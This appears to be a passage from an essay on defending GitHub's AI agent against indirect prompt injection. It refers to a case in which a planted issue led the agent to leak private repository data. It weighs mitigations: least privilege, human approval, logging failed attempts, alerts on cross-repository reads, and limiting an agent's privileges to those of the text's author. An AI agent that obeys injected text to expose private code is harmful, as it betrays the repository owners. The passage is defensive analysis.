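OWASP's guidance on prompt injection puts more weight on limiting the damage. It recommends marking outside content, giving a model the least privilege it needs and having a person approve high-risk actions. GitHub's product supports all three, but leaves the last two largely to each project. A narrower token would have prevented Noma's leak. A reviewer who knew the quoted file was private might also have caught it. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma makes similar recommendations and also advises limiting what agents can post in public.

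David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, advises watching for failed attempts. That advice fits this case well because GitHub's logs record tool calls and network requests, so Levi's unsuccessful variations would have left traces. mcp.directory suggests an alert whenever an agent reads a repository other than the one that started its run. Ordinary code could detect such reads without judging any text.

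GitHub is also unusually well placed to apply the rule David C relays, that an agent should drop its privileges to those of the text's author, because it records who wrote each issue and which repositories that person can read. Under this rule, an agent answering a stranger couldn't open the private repository, because the stranger can't.

The rule would also prevent a legitimate use of wide access. A company may want its agent to consult private code when answering a customer's question in public, because the cause of the customer's problem may be there. Under the rule, the agent would have to answer from public material alone, or an employee with access to the private code would have to start a separate run and check the answer before it appeared.
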